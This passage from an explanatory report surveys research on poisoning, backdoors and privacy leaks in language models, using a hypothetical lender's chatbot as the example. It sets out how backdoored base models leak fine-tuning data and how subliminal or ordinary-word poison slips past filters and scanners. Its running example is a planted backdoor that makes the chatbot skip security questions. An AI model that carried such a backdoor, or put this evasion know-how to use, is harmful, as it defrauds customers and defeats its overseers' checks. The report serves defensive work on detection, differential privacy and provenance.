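In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the parameters of image and text classifiers so that parts of the model would each store one fine-tuning record and then switch off, which protected the record from later training. They reconstructed dozens of images and sentences by reading the finished model's parameters. An attacker limited to queries could tell with certainty whether a record chosen in advance was in the data, but could reconstruct records only from simple models. The tampering lowered accuracy. The researchers did not test models that generate text.

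Wen and colleagues published a paper the same month, also called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which used a tampered model to make membership inference more precise. They recommend that model makers publish checksums so that developers can detect altered copies, but a checksum doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the publisher of an open language model trains a backdoor into it before release. After a developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 private question-and-answer pairs, the publisher extracts the questions through the ordinary chat interface. The researchers counted a question as recovered only if the model reproduced it word for word. They recovered up to 76.3% in realistic conditions, or about 3,800 questions, and 94.9% when the attacker knew how the questions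 began. The tampered models did as well as clean ones on general tests, and more fine-tuning made the leak worse.

The attack recovers the user's half of each record, which is where customers give their names and addresses in the lender's transcripts. But the questions in these tests were mostly short, and long conversations might be harder to reproduce exactly.

The leak depends on a fine-tuning setting. Many tools calculate the loss on the whole record, so the model learns to predict the questions as well as the answers. When the researchers calculated it on the answers alone, the average overlap between the model's outputs and real questions fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, lower than for an untampered model trained on whole records. But training on the answers alone also made the word-planting attack in *PoisonForge* more effective. The lender should probably still do it, because its transcripts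 contain so much personal data.

Other components can also leak data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* describes how code shipped with a model can search for passwords and ID numbers during fine-tuning. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), a small change to the training software hid training images in a model's parameters without reducing its performance. Fine-tuning on the company's own machines does not prevent either attack.

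### Compared with copying the bucket

| | Copying the bucket | Questioning an ordinary model | Questioning a poisoned or tampered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every file the credential can read | Scattered passages | A few chosen secrets, or most of the users' questions |
| Reliability | Exact copies | Real and invented details look alike | Better, but many outputs are still wrong |
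| Where it may leave traces | Storage access logs | Chat logs | Chat logs |

A thief with the right key would much rather copy the bucket than extract personal data through the model. The model is more useful to someone without a key, and the lender offers it to every customer.

Storage logs and chatbot logs may both fail to reveal the theft. Owners often don't keep detailed storage logs, and a request for training data reaches a chatbot in the same way as any other question. The number of requests could expose the attacker, since Zhang and colleagues collected up to 100,000 outputs even in their smaller runs. If the lender published the model or a thief copied it, the attacker could question it on their own computer and leave no logs. The lender also can't stop this leak by cancelling a key or emptying the bucket, because the data is in the model's parameters.

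### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, $M$ the training process, and $S$ any set of possible models, such as all those that would reveal a certain customer's address. Training is differentially private if, for every such choice,

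$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e$, or about 2.7. If a model trained without the customer's record has a 1% chance of revealing the address, a model trained with the record has at most about a 2.7% chance.

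The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which limits how far each record can move the parameters in a training step, then adds random noise. This protects outliers in particular, because their effect would otherwise be the largest. It also works on a poisoned dataset, because the definition of differential privacy covers every possible dataset $D$.

The same definition limits what poisoned records can do. If $k$ records differ, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$:

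| Records that differ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 1.13 | about 163,000 |
| 250 | about 12 | about $10^{108}$ |

If clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that skips security questions after a certain phrase, then with 250 poisoned records and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the chance is at most about 12 in a million. With $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is far above 100%, so it doesn't limit the chance at all.

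Even the first figure understates the risk, because $\delta$ grows as well. For 250 records at $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta$ is multiplied by about 1,100, so a $\delta$ of one in 100,000 becomes 1.1%, far more than the 12 in a million.

The row for 12 records applies to the customer with 12 complaints. At $\varepsilon=1$, a per-record guarantee gives that customer very little protection. To protect that customer better, the lender would have to treat all of a customer's transcripts as one record, which requires more noise.

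Al Mamun and colleagues report that DP-SGD stopped poisoned models from outputting the secrets directly, but that an attack comparing the model's loss on many possible secrets still recovered them. This doesn't break the guarantee, which covers every way of examining a model. If a random nine-digit number appears in one record and $\varepsilon=8$, an attacker's chance of guessing it is at most about 3 in a million, ignoring $\delta$. Reliable recovery therefore requires a larger $\varepsilon$, a shorter list of candidates or a secret that appears in several records.

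Some developers accept values of $\varepsilon$ above 8, where the factor for one record is at least about 3,000, because they expect real leaks to stay well below the bound. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can leak almost as much as the bound allows. A loose guarantee is therefore unsafe if the lender doesn't trust the base model's publisher.

### What the protection costs

The noise that DP-SGD adds to hide individual records also keeps the model from learning some of what it should. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a tampered 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with and without DP-SGD.

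| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy on new problems | Average overlap with training questions |
|---|---|---|
| No DP-SGD | 14.0% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

DP-SGD nearly stopped the leak even at $\varepsilon=100$, where the formal guarantee is meaningless. But the model also lost two-thirds of its accuracy, and training took about 1.5 times the time and memory. The lender would probably lose less accuracy with 100,000 transcripts, because each one affects the result less and so takes less noise to hide. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is 400 times stricter than the lowest value in the table, so a useful bound on 250 poisoned records looks unachievable for a fine-tuned model like this one. DP-SGD might still weaken such an attack in practice, as it weakened the leak, but these experiments didn't test that.

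Few developers appear to train whole language models with differential privacy. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) was the largest open model trained entirely this way when it was released, and it had only 1 billion parameters. Its developers warn that using differential privacy only for fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because it leaves the pretraining data exposed. The lender could protect its own customers by fine-tuning this way, but not the people whose details were already in the model it downloaded.

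## Can poisoned records be found by inspecting data or models?

Inspection can find poisoned records that look unusual, such as ones containing a trigger string, but it often misses records that read like ordinary data. Developers can check records before training, trace a bad answer back to the records that contributed to it, or scan the finished model for a backdoor. Each method relies on an assumption about the poison, and an attacker who knows the method can try to design poison that violates that assumption.

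### Filters that read each record

Rule-based filters reject records for features such as length, repetition or banned words, and quality filters score how closely a text resembles good writing. Developers built most of these filters to remove junk, so they catch poisoned records only if the records look like junk. Some planted web comments get through, and a well-written false transcript probably would too.

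Other filters look specifically for signs of poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these. One compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted one, which exposes a trigger inserted many times. The other uses a second language model to pick out suspicious records. On a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word, both filters caught every poisoned record. The word count flagged no clean records, while the language model flagged 6% of them, because some records without the trigger were harmful anyway.

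The word count fails when the poison uses ordinary words. It caught none of the poisoned records in a dataset of answers about Israeli dishes. The language model caught all of them, but only after the researchers had told it how the attack worked, which a real developer wouldn't know.

### What a low false-positive rate costs

On a dataset with no poison, the word count flagged 3.6% of the records and the language model flagged 7.8%. The table applies those rates to the lender's transcripts and to the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues pretrained their largest model, assuming documents of 1,680 tokens each.

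| Dataset | Poisoned records | Good records flagged at 3.6% | Good records flagged at 7.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transcripts | 250 | 3,600 | 7,800 |
| About 155 million documents | 250 | 5.6 million | 12 million |

Even if the word count caught all 250 false transcripts, about 94% of the 3,850 transcripts it flagged would be genuine. The lender could still use it, because one person could read them all in about 320 hours at five minutes each. Reading 5.6 million documents at that pace would take more than 200 years of full-time work, so a pretraining developer would have to discard them unread.

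Developers already throw away much of what they crawl, so losing 3.6% of a huge dataset may not matter much in itself. But a filter that flags unusual text will remove a larger share of the transcripts from customers with rare loans or imperfect English, and the model will then work less well for those customers. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6 in a million for poisoned documents to make up at least half of those flagged. A test on 50,000 records is far too small to measure a rate that low.

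A filter can stop an attack even if it misses some of the poisoned records. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents failed with 100, so removing 60% of the poison would have stopped it. The attacker could respond by planting more documents, but would need 2,500 for 250 to survive a filter that catches 90%.

### Outliers in a model's internal representations

Poisoned records that look normal to a reader may still have something in common in a network's internal representations, because the network has learned to respond to the trigger.

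Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for the direction in which the representations vary most. If $r_i$ is the representation of record $i$, $\bar r$ is the average and $v$ is that direction, the record's score is

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

One 2018 method scores the records, and the developer removes those with the highest scores. Activation clustering, also from 2018, splits the records that share a label into two groups based on the model's representations of them and treats a small, distinct group as suspect.

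Both methods assume that the poisoned records are a minority and that their shared feature stands out more than the natural differences in the data. The second assumption is doubtful for the lender. Its 250 false transcripts might form a group, but so might 250 genuine ones about a discontinued loan or from customers who write in Polish. The methods also suit classifiers better than chatbots, because a chatbot's training data lacks the labels that divide a classifier's data into groups that should be fairly uniform.

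### Tracing a bad answer to its records

Influence tracing starts from a bad answer and estimates which training records made it more likely. Retraining the model without each record in turn would settle the question, but it would take 100,250 training runs for the lender. Influence functions approximate the result. For a model trained on $n$ records, removing record $z$ changes the loss on the bad answer $z_t$ by roughly

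$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(\theta;z_t)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta;z)$$

Each $\nabla\ell$ shows how a small change in the parameters would change the loss on that record or answer. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. A large positive result means the model would have been less likely to give the bad answer if it had not been trained on the record.

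The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large language models before that. They also have to approximate $H$, which would have about $1.7\times10^{20}$ entries for a model with 13 billion parameters. If 250 similar transcripts taught the model to skip a security question, each might get a low score, because removing any one of them would change very little.

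Tracing also has to start from a bad answer, and a backdoor produces none until someone uses the trigger, so tracing is more useful after an incident. If a fraudster talked their way past the lender's chatbot, the lender could search for the transcripts that taught it to respond that way. The lender would need the exact files used in training, which may no longer be in the bucket.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that looks for the influence of poisoned data on the model itself. The method can flag a model as suspicious but doesn't identify the records responsible. Neither *ToxScreen* nor the work by Draganov and colleagues tested whether tracing can find planted records in a language model's training data.

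### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Li and colleagues note that defences used at this stage typically need full access to the model and a small set of clean data. Simple detectors that use a model's internal activity can work well, but only if the tester already has prompts that trigger the backdoor.

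Microsoft researchers tried to avoid these requirements. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on the fact that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned records. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these may reproduce poisoned records.
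2. It searches the outputs for fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment when processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

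The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, that result is still consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as 20%. Most misses happened because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or was not selected for the final ten.

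Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's interface. It is also less suited to triggers that are situations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled freely from the model was related to the backdoor. The test didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step, sampling outputs, would often fail on a backdoor like this. A lender would have the same problem finding a backdoor that makes its chatbot relax its checks for upset callers.

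Hughes and colleagues instead let the defender know which bad behaviour to look for. Their benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on roughly 150 prompts each, then ranked the tokens and the trigger by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

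This overstates what a defender could achieve, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates and tried each one in the position used in training. False triggers were also common. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking there was meaningless. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th. Measuring how each candidate affected the model's parameters ruled out most of the false triggers, but no method found every backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues worked out triggers based on meaning in toy models but failed to do so in more realistic settings.

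Two papers from November 2026 look for backdoors in model weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested without running the models, which had only a few hundred million parameters. The method failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) concludes that its scanner can help decide which models to investigate but can't show that a model is clean.

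### Subliminal learning

Filters and outlier detection look for something wrong with the records. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that training data can change a model's behaviour even when its content seems unrelated to the change, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on only the answers that contained nothing but numbers. The student often named the same animal as its favourite.

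A person checking these records would see only numbers. The preference seems to come from slight patterns in the teacher's choice of numbers across thousands of records, so there may be no single record that a reviewer could identify as poisoned.

The original subliminal learning effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. The effect faded when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the model's instructions. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in 12.9% without them. Subliminal learning also usually fails when the teacher and student are different models.

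Draganov and colleagues made a version that works across different models. They instructed a teacher model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it give short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a language model flagged as favouring it. The remaining answers looked merely concise, but student models trained on them often named the target as their favourite.

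Filters caught fewer than 6% of these poisoned records, about the same share as they flag by mistake in clean data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after each defence. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of records removed at random | Filtered by a language model told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
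| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 72% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 78% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 65% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That seems to understate paraphrasing, which cut the effect by at least half for three of the four targets but didn't help with the fourth. The test also put spectral signatures at a disadvantage, because every record in the dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from, and the representations came from a general text model that had never learned the attack.

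Questioning the finished model worked better. With direct questions, a judging model flagged a problem in 100% of tests of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. This check did much worse when the researchers made the preference appear only in response to a trigger.

The attack also requires poisoning a large share of the data. Its success depended on that share rather than the number of poisoned records, and the version with a trigger used a dataset that was half poisoned. A fraudster with 250 false chats couldn't do this to the lender, but a supplier who sold the lender 50,000 AI-written conversations might be able to, and reading the conversations would not reveal the attack.

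### Voting instead of searching

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned records without trying to find them. It splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. Each record is assigned to a part by its hash, so adding a record cannot move any of the others. One inserted record therefore affects only one classifier. Altering a record can affect two, because the new version may join a different part from the old one.

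Suppose 250 models vote 170 to 80 that a caller must answer a security question. Each model that an attacker turns takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the lead of 90 shrinks by two. After 44 changes the vote is 126 to 124, and the answer stands. After 45 it is tied. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer is certain to survive

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

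changes, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, that is 44 or 45. This holds whatever the inserted records contain, so nobody has to recognise them as poison. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does nothing without poisoned training data.

But 250 poisoned records are too many for this guarantee, which covers at most 125 even when the vote is unanimous. If the hash scattered the 250 records at random, they would reach about 158 of the 250 models, and an attacker who knew the hash could choose which models to reach. To guarantee the result of a 68% to 32% vote against 250 poisoned records, the lender would need about 1,400 models, each trained on only about 70 transcripts.

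The attack might still fail, because the guarantee assumes that one poisoned record can corrupt a model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned records. If each of the lender's models needed 50, corrupting 45 of them would take 2,250. Splitting the data could therefore give much more protection in practice than anyone can prove.

Levine and Feizi's image tests show that training each model on a small part of the data makes it less accurate. The last column gives the number of changes to the data that the models can tolerate while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

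| Task | Changes covered | Models | Accuracy | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Any insertions or deletions | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Small photos | Any insertions or deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photos | Any insertions or deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photos | Label flips only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |

The last row uses a variant in which every model learns from all the images but sees only its own share of the labels. It would suit the case of the lender's contractor, who can change labels but not transcripts.

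Splitting the training data among many models that vote on each answer is impractical for large language models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 250 models leaves about a billion each, which is enough for a model of only 52 million parameters by the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training 250 models of 13 billion parameters each would take 65 trillion tokens. All 250 models would also have to answer every question, and their free-text answers would rarely match closely enough to count as votes.

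The lender could instead fine-tune 250 copies of one pretrained model to make a single yes-or-no decision. The guarantee would then cover the lender's transcripts but not the pretrained model, since any backdoor there would be in every copy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models. There may not be much more to gain, however. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), these methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

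### What inspection can settle

Inspection is much better at confirming poison than at ruling it out. If a scanner recovers a trigger, anyone with the model can test whether it works. If the scanner finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of backdoor that the scanner wasn't built to detect. Combining methods helps but leaves large gaps. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports tests in which defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another.

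The cheapest useful checks for the lender are to compare word counts with those in older transcripts, have a person review whatever that flags, and ask the finished model directly about fees and security checks. These checks would probably catch a careless attacker and make the attack harder for a careful one.

They would not catch a false transcript in which an employee kindly waives a security question for a distressed caller. Real staff sometimes do this, so a genuine transcript could match it word for word. The lender could tell them apart only by checking whether the conversation took place.

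## What can provenance records prove about training data?

A provenance record can show where a training file came from and whether anyone has changed it since a given time, but it can't show that the contents are true. Good records would reveal that someone edited a transcript after the lender approved it, and would help the lender recover from an attack. They would not expose a false transcript that was already in the data when the lender approved it.

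### Hashes, manifests and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The chance that an altered file happens to keep its old hash is about 1 in $10^{77}$, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file on purpose.

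A snapshot is a copy of a dataset frozen at one moment, and its manifest lists each file with its hash. On its own, a manifest gives little protection against an attacker with write permission, who can alter a transcript and replace its hash in the manifest. *Caleta* (2026), a paper about a tool for running language models locally, likewise notes that a comparison is only as secure as the source of the expected hash. The tool compares hashes but doesn't sign its manifests.

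A digital signature makes the manifest itself hard to forge. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that manifest. The lender's training job should accept a snapshot only if it meets three conditions:

1. The signature on the manifest is valid.
2. Every listed file is present and has the listed hash.
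3. The snapshot contains no file that the manifest doesn't list.

The last condition is easy to forget. Without it, a job that reads everything in a folder would train on an added file even though the hashes of all the original files still match.

Storing a 32-byte hash of every transcript would take the lender only 3.2 megabytes. The lender could then tell exactly which transcript had changed, whereas the hash of a file holding 1,000 transcripts shows only that something in the file has changed.

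### A file altered after approval

Suppose the lender packs its 100,000 transcripts into 100 files. On Monday a data manager approves them and signs the manifest with a key kept outside the bucket. On Wednesday a thief with the cleaning program's credential replaces 250 transcripts in file 37 with false ones. On Friday the training job copies the files to its own machine and hashes the copies, so that nobody can swap a file after the check. The signature is valid, but file 37's hash doesn't match the manifest, so the job rejects the snapshot.

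*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in four countries, recommends much the same response. If a database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the owner should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

A mismatch doesn't show that anyone meant harm. An employee may have corrected a wrong late fee and forgotten to have the new version signed. If staff get used to re-signing whatever fails, the check will soon stop protecting the data. The agencies recommend storing each lasting change as a new entry, with a note of what changed and the signature of the person who changed it, which gives staff a proper way to make honest corrections.

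### What a match proves

If the snapshot passes, the lender knows its files are byte-for-byte identical to the ones the key's holder signed. This assumes nobody has stolen the key or broken the hash function. The lender still doesn't know whether the signer read the transcripts, whether the conversations took place, or whether the staff in them gave correct answers.

| What happened | Does the hash check stop it? | What good records may still show |
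|---|---|---|
| A thief edits a cleaned file after approval | Yes | Which file changed, and between which dates |
| A fraudster plants conversations through the customer chat | No | The accounts and sessions they came from |
| A contractor flips labels before approval | No | Who labelled the batch |
| A publisher poisons a public dataset before release | No | Which dataset and version |
| Someone poisoned the base model's pretraining data | No | The model's publisher and hash |

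A signature could do harm if staff treat it as a mark of quality. The agencies want organisations to check a dataset for malicious material before taking it in, and to sign it at that point. But inspection misses a lot of poison, so poisoned data can end up with a valid signature.

Records can help detect some planted transcripts that look genuine. If the chat software gives every conversation a session number, the lender can check the transcripts against a separate log of sessions. A transcript that a thief invented and wrote straight into the raw bucket would have no matching session. This check would miss a real conversation between a fraudster and the lender's staff, because that session would be in the log.

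### Stolen signing keys

A thief who has both write permission and the signing key can alter a file, update the manifest and sign it again, and the training job will accept the result. The lender therefore gains little from signatures if it gives the key to the cleaning program, because one stolen credential would then let a thief both change the files and sign the manifest.

An append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change old ones, makes such a forgery easier to notice. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that combines signatures for datasets and models with a log of this kind. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording the hashes of training datasets in such a log before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the history afterwards. If a thief re-signed the lender's March snapshot, the log would contain two entries for it, and the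 manager might spot the one they hadn't made, but only if they checked the log.

If someone stole the signing key, the lender would have to revoke it and distrust everything signed since the theft. A log with reliable dates would let the lender keep the snapshots signed earlier. If the lender couldn't tell when the theft happened, it would have to approve every snapshot again.

### Which source and which step produced each file

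A lineage record connects a file to its sources and to the programs that processed it. For each step, it should list the hashes of the input and output files, the program and its version, the settings, the identity that ran the program, and the time. An investigator can follow these entries backwards from a training file to its source, or forwards to the models trained on it.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes extending this chain to the model with signed records that link the model's hash to the versions and hashes of its datasets, their sampling rules, and the training code. Without this link, a signed manifest shows that a clean snapshot existed but not that anyone trained this model on it.

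Provenance records are only as reliable as the software that writes them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that hashes datasets and models during training and signs the result. The system allows only a fixed training workflow, because people who could run their own code during training might falsify the record. Developers who need custom training scripts can't use it yet.

Ordinary cleaning can also break the link to the source. When a program merges 40 files into one, the new file's hash has no relation to the old ones, so each record needs to keep a label naming its source. Deduplication can erase the fact that a claim came from more than one source. Suppose the same false claim about fees arrives in a public dataset and in a customer chat, and the program keeps only the chat copy. If the lender later deletes everything it got from the public dataset, the claim will stay. The record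 for the surviving copy should therefore name every source that contained the claim.

Rewritten text is the hardest to trace, since a paraphrase may share no sentence with the original. Only a log made when the text was rewritten can connect the two. The poison may survive rewriting even if that connection is lost. In the web-comment experiments, most of the planted claims favouring one company survived.

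### Web pages that change for honest reasons

Hashes can protect a fixed list of images, but they work badly on the open web, where site owners often correct mistakes and replace adverts. A hash check would reject these changes along with an attacker's, and when a crawler visits a page for the first time, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

For web-crawled data, the NSA and its partners suggest checking whether sites agree, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. This would stop someone who controls one website. It would be less effective against automated comments on thousands of sites, and it would discard true information that appears on only a few pages, such as a small lender's fees. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. A company that pretrains large language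 models could hardly follow that advice, since most of its text comes from web pages.

A developer can still sign its own copy of a crawl. The signature protects the copy from later tampering, including by the developer's own staff, but does not remove anything false that the pages contained when they were crawled.

### Recovering from an attack

With good records, the lender could recover from a poisoned model in four steps:

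1. Find the first bad version. Search the snapshots for a known false transcript, then check the lineage record to see how it got in and what else came the same way.
2. List the affected models. These include every model trained on a bad snapshot and any model that someone later built from one of those.
3. Return to the last snapshot from before the attack.
4. Retrain from that snapshot and from a base model that is not itself affected.

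Suppose the lender keeps monthly snapshots and discovers in July that false transcripts first appeared in April. If it restores the March snapshot, it loses three months of genuine transcripts until it has checked them again, and some of those may need to stay out. For example, if the lender deployed a poisoned chatbot in April, transcripts from May and June may show the chatbot skipping security questions. Nobody planted these conversations, but they would train the next model to do the same, so the lineage record should name the model that wrote each reply.

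If the lender found and deleted only 200 of its 250 false transcripts, then retrained on the rest of its July data, the remaining 50 might still be enough for a backdoor. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports a similar test, in which researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the manipulated records they had identified. Identifying 80% of them was not enough to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the trigger from the remaining poison.

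A snapshot from before the attack contains none of the 250, so the lender can use it without recognising any of them. This is probably the best practical reason to keep old versions.

Old versions also hold personal data, which makes them worth stealing, and they may include customers whose records the lender has since deleted from its current set. Keeping only the hashes would avoid this, but the lender couldn't retrain a model from them. The NSA guidance recommends an append-only database where feasible, while accepting that owners may need to delete older material. The lender has to decide how far back to keep full versions.

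### Trying to make a model forget

The lender can retrain by repeating a fine-tuning run of hours or days, but a company that has spent months pretraining a model would much rather repair it. Machine unlearning is meant to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain records, using a fraction of the computation that retraining needs. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the idea gained importance with privacy laws that give people a right to have their data erased.

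In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. In the test shown in the table, 1,250 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned to lower a classifier's overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on clean test images |
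|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any repair | 69.6% |
| After more training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| After SCRUB, a specialised unlearning method | 84.2% |
| After more training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| After retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Retrained completely without the poison | 89.2% |

More training on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy here, but it usually failed against poison aimed at particular images. No method removed every kind of poison, and some that worked on images did not work on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Most of the methods looked successful on a standard membership inference test, but a more sensitive test showed that traces of the poisoned records remained. A developer who relied on the standard test could easily have put a poisoned model back into service.

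Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned records move a model's parameters further than clean ones do, so a small compute budget may not be enough to move them back. Poisoned records also seem to move the parameters in a direction that clean records barely affect. The researchers tested these ideas only on simple linear models, but the second fits the earlier finding that clean data does little to dilute a backdoor.

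Other results are more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method, removed a simple image backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated records. Schoepf and Foster refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the original method on images with subtler poison, it did not match retraining. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack.

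Knowing the trigger helps much more. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a way to train a poisoned language model to output its own trigger. Unlearning with these triggers cut the success rates of five attacks to about 5% or less. With triggers guessed by a standard search method, the same attacks still worked 36% to 100% of the time.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor also weakens unknown ones. The study used six language models with up to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training the model to ignore the trigger that switched it to German also suppressed the backdoor that switched it to French, while the same amount of training on clean text alone did not. Backdoors that made a model output a fixed sentence largely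 survived the removal of other types.

Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. But the researchers' backdoors had very similar triggers, they planted most of them in the same way, and they did not test a trigger like an upset caller. The lender can retrain cheaply, so it has little reason to risk using any of these methods.

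### The 2025 agency guidance

The NSA wrote its guidance with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Version 1.0 dates from May 2025, and no later version seems to have been published. The guidance is not legally binding. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

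Besides hashes and signed revisions, the agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger of every change to the data, so that no single person can alter it unnoticed. They also recommend that buyers ask suppliers of datasets and base models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certificate much weaker, because a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign it.

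The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues showed five months later that this hardly helps against a backdoor. The guidance also treats a sudden change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign of ordinary drift, but a backdoor usually causes neither kind of change.

### Standards and how far people use them

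Several standards give organisations a common format for these records. Most come from the software industry, where companies similarly need to know what went into a program. A bill of materials, for example, lists a product's components. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes the main standards.

| Standard or tool | What it records |
|---|---|
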